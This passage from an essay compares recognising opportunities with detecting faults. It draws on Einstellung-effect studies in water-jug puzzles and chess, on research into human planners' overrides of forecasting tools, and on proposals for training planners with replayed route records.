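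This comparison shows what experienced people look for, but not that they find more or better opportunities. Experience also may not have caused the difference. People whose first business failed may be less likely to start another, so the repeat entrepreneurs may have had better judgement from the beginning.

### How a good plan can hide a better one

A person who already has a workable solution often fails to see a better one. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect. Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water using jugs. After five puzzles that people could solve by the same method, over 80% kept using that method on puzzles that also had a shorter solution. *Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) explains that people don't realise they should look for a better method because the old one still works.

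Luchins then set a puzzle that could be solved only by the shorter method. Of the people who had practised the old method, 64% failed, compared with 5% of a group who had not. Many of them said the puzzle had no solution. They could tell that their method didn't work but couldn't find another, so detecting a fault doesn't guarantee that a person will see the alternative.

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, showed how the effect works by tracking the eyes of expert chess players. They asked the players to find the shortest win in a position that had both a five-move checkmate every good player knows and a less familiar three-move win. The players all saw the familiar win quickly and said they were looking for a shorter one, but they kept looking back at the squares that mattered for the familiar win, and none of them found the shorter one. Another group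 saw the same position with one piece moved so that the familiar win no longer worked, and all of them found the three-move win.

*The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) reports the results of a separate experiment in which players at several levels tried the original position, and those who failed then saw the altered one.

| Level of player | Found the shorter win while the familiar one was possible | Found it once the familiar one was impossible |
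|---|---|---|
| International Master | 50% | 100% |
| Master | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Master | 0% | 100% |

Weaker players were shown only the altered position, which lacked the familiar win. Candidate Masters did no better with the familiar win available than average players did without it, although an average player would normally have almost no chance of beating a Candidate Master. The familiar win affected the strongest players least, perhaps because they know more ways of solving a problem and notice finer details.

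Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, came closer to comparing an opportunity with a fault. They asked 17 experts and 17 novices to choose White's best move in positions where a familiar attack seemed possible but didn't quite work. In one position, the familiar move still helped White, but White had a better move elsewhere on the board. In three others, the familiar move was a blunder.

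Eight experts and eight novices chose the familiar move when it was good but not the best. No expert chose it when it was a blunder, and most novices avoided it too. Expertise therefore protected players from blunders but made them no less likely to settle for a good move. It did help those who looked further, since the other nine experts all found one of the best moves.

Sheridan and Reingold suggest that when the familiar move is a blunder, players get feedback that it won't work, which may motivate them to search for another. They get no such feedback when the move is good. But the familiar move was good in only one position in the experiment, so something else about that position may have made the better move hard to see. Six of the 16 players who chose the familiar move hadn't ruled out that it led to checkmate, so they had partly misjudged it.

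In these experiments the familiar solution came from the players' memory, whereas a planner's comes from the model. That may have the same effect, as the results for pilots who received a finished route suggest. The chess results also suggest that a planner could ask herself what she would do if the model's route weren't available. Ruling out the familiar win helped every player who had missed the shorter one to find it, although they took 78 seconds, compared with 37 seconds for similar players who had seen only the altered position. The exercise might help planners less, because they would only be imagining that the route was unavailable.

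### What overrides can show about opportunities

Firms' records of overrides might seem to show whether planners are worse at judging opportunities than at finding faults. Planners often raise a forecast when they expect good news, such as a promotion or a new customer, and lower it when they expect bad news. Across six studies, Fildes and colleagues found that upward adjustments were more likely than downward ones to make forecasts worse.

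A planner who raises a forecast is claiming that it is wrong, so she is trying to correct a fault, even if her reason is good news. She recognises an opportunity when the plan is acceptable but she thinks of a better one, such as moving a promotion to a week when the delivery lorries have spare room.

The poor record of upward adjustments isn't clear evidence of bad judgement about good news either. Planners may judge promotions well but overestimate their size, or they may give in to colleagues who want a high forecast. In the invented figures below, two planners each adjust the forecasts for four promotions.

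| Bottles added by each planner | Extra sales, optimistic planner | Extra sales, planner who can't judge promotions |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 300 |
| 400 | 200 | 100 |
| 600 | 300 | 400 |
| 800 | 400 | 200 |

Both planners add 500 bottles on average, and both sets of promotions sell an extra 250 on average, so both planners overestimate by 250 on average. Halving the optimistic planner's adjustments would make them all correct. Halving the other planner's adjustments would leave an average error of 150 bottles. Her firm would do better to ignore her adjustments and add 250 bottles for every promotion, which would cut the average error to 100. To tell the two planners apart, a firm has to check whether larger adjustments go with larger increases in sales.

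The planners in the four-company study seem to have been somewhere in between. Their larger upward adjustments were usually in the right direction, so they had some real judgement, but a minority of adjustments must have been too far wrong for rescaling to fix.

Research on entrepreneurs gives another reason to separate optimism from judgement. Dyer et al. (2008) report that biases such as overconfidence don't appear to directly affect whether entrepreneurs recognise an opportunity, but seem to make them persist with it. Planners might likewise pick the right promotions and then expect too much of them.

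A firm can test for pressure from the sales team by having planners record a private forecast before they meet with it. If the private forecasts are accurate and the agreed ones are too high, the meeting is raising the forecasts. If both are too high by the same amount, the planners are probably optimistic.

The results of Kesavan and Kushwaha's field experiment seem to suggest the opposite, because merchants did better than the tool on growing products, where one might expect to find the most opportunities. But the tool had less sales history for those products, so the merchants may have been correcting its faults. It would help to know which overrides made the money. The merchants' success would be evidence that they are good at recognising opportunities if they gained by raising orders that were already acceptable, but not if they gained mainly by cutting orders for products that were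 growing more slowly than the tool predicted. The firm could also give the tool whatever the merchants knew and see whether their advantage disappeared.

The Zalando managers who went beyond the algorithm's safety limits may have come closer to recognising an opportunity in the strict sense, because the algorithm's price was acceptable within those limits and they saw a better one outside them. But an algorithm with looser limits might have found the same prices.

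Records of overrides also leave out the opportunities that planners missed. To know what share of opportunities its planners find, a firm has to review past plans using everything it has since learned and count the better plans that were possible.

### Whether both skills are pattern recognition

Recognising an opportunity and detecting a fault may be the same ability applied to different cases. Klein (2008) emphasises in *Naturalistic Decision Making* that experience lets people categorise situations quickly. The nurse who saw that a baby had an infection and the entrepreneur who sees a product in two unrelated trends both recognised a pattern that other people missed. A planner who knows her region well is more likely to know about both the bridge and the depot.

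Fixation may also affect people who look for faults. Radiologists who find one abnormality in an image can miss others. Sheridan and Reingold suggest that, as in chess, the first discovery could draw attention to similar features and away from different ones, but researchers still disagree about the cause.

The chess results are the best reason to doubt that recognising an opportunity and detecting a fault are the same skill. The same experts rejected every blunder, yet almost half settled for a second-best move. Recognising a familiar attack was part of the problem. Experts looked at the area of that attack within about 0.4 seconds on average, compared with 0.7 seconds for novices. The knowledge that helps experts think of a good plan so quickly can also keep their attention on it.

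Recognising an opportunity and detecting a fault probably depend on much of the same knowledge but need different habits. A planner often looks for a fault because something surprises her, such as a forecast that seems too low for a promotion week. When a plan looks fine, nothing prompts her to look for a better one, so she has to decide to do it herself. A firm therefore shouldn't assume that the planners who catch the most faults will also be the best at improving sound plans.

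### Training people to notice opportunities

DeTienne and Chandler (2004) tested whether people can learn to identify opportunities. They taught business students techniques for generating ideas and compared these students with untrained ones. The trained students came up with more business ideas, and more innovative ones. More recently, researchers have proposed questionnaires about the features people look for in an opportunity, which students can use to assess themselves.

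These measures don't show whether the ideas would have made money. A planner may spend a morning suggesting 40 original changes to a delivery route without improving it. The students also started without a plan, whereas planners usually start with an acceptable one, and in the chess experiments having an acceptable solution kept people from finding a better one.

Practice at finding faults may not help planners much in recognising opportunities either. In a typical exercise, a trainee should approve a sound plan and move on, but to recognise an opportunity she would have to keep thinking at that point. The space-capsule experiments showed that practice doesn't always carry over even from one kind of fault to another, so there is little reason to expect it to carry over to a task with no fault.

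Too much attention to faults could even do harm. According to a description of the book, Klein's *Seeing What Others Don't* criticises organisations that claim to want new ideas but block disruptive ones and give priority to avoiding mistakes. A haulage firm that rewards planners only for catching faults and approving sound plans gives them no reason to phone the depot. Planners also risk blame if they add a stop to collect a load and it makes a delivery late, but not if they never think of collecting it.

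A firm could train planners to recognise opportunities by replaying its own records, as it might to train them to detect faults. Suppose it takes 200 past routes and uses a computer to find 30 on which a second load would have gained an average of £165. The planner decides whether to change each of the 200 routes, and then learns what was possible.

The score should measure the planner's net gain rather than the number of opportunities she recognises. A planner who finds 12 of the 30 loads but proposes ten changes that would each have lost £50 makes a net gain of £1,480. One who finds 20 loads but proposes 60 such changes gains only £300.

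This exercise doesn't cover the opportunities that a computer can't find in the records, which are the ones a firm most needs its planners to spot. To test planners' ideas for these, the firm could ask them to submit each proposed improvement before the lorry leaves and then block half of the proposals at random, as Zalando did with price overrides.
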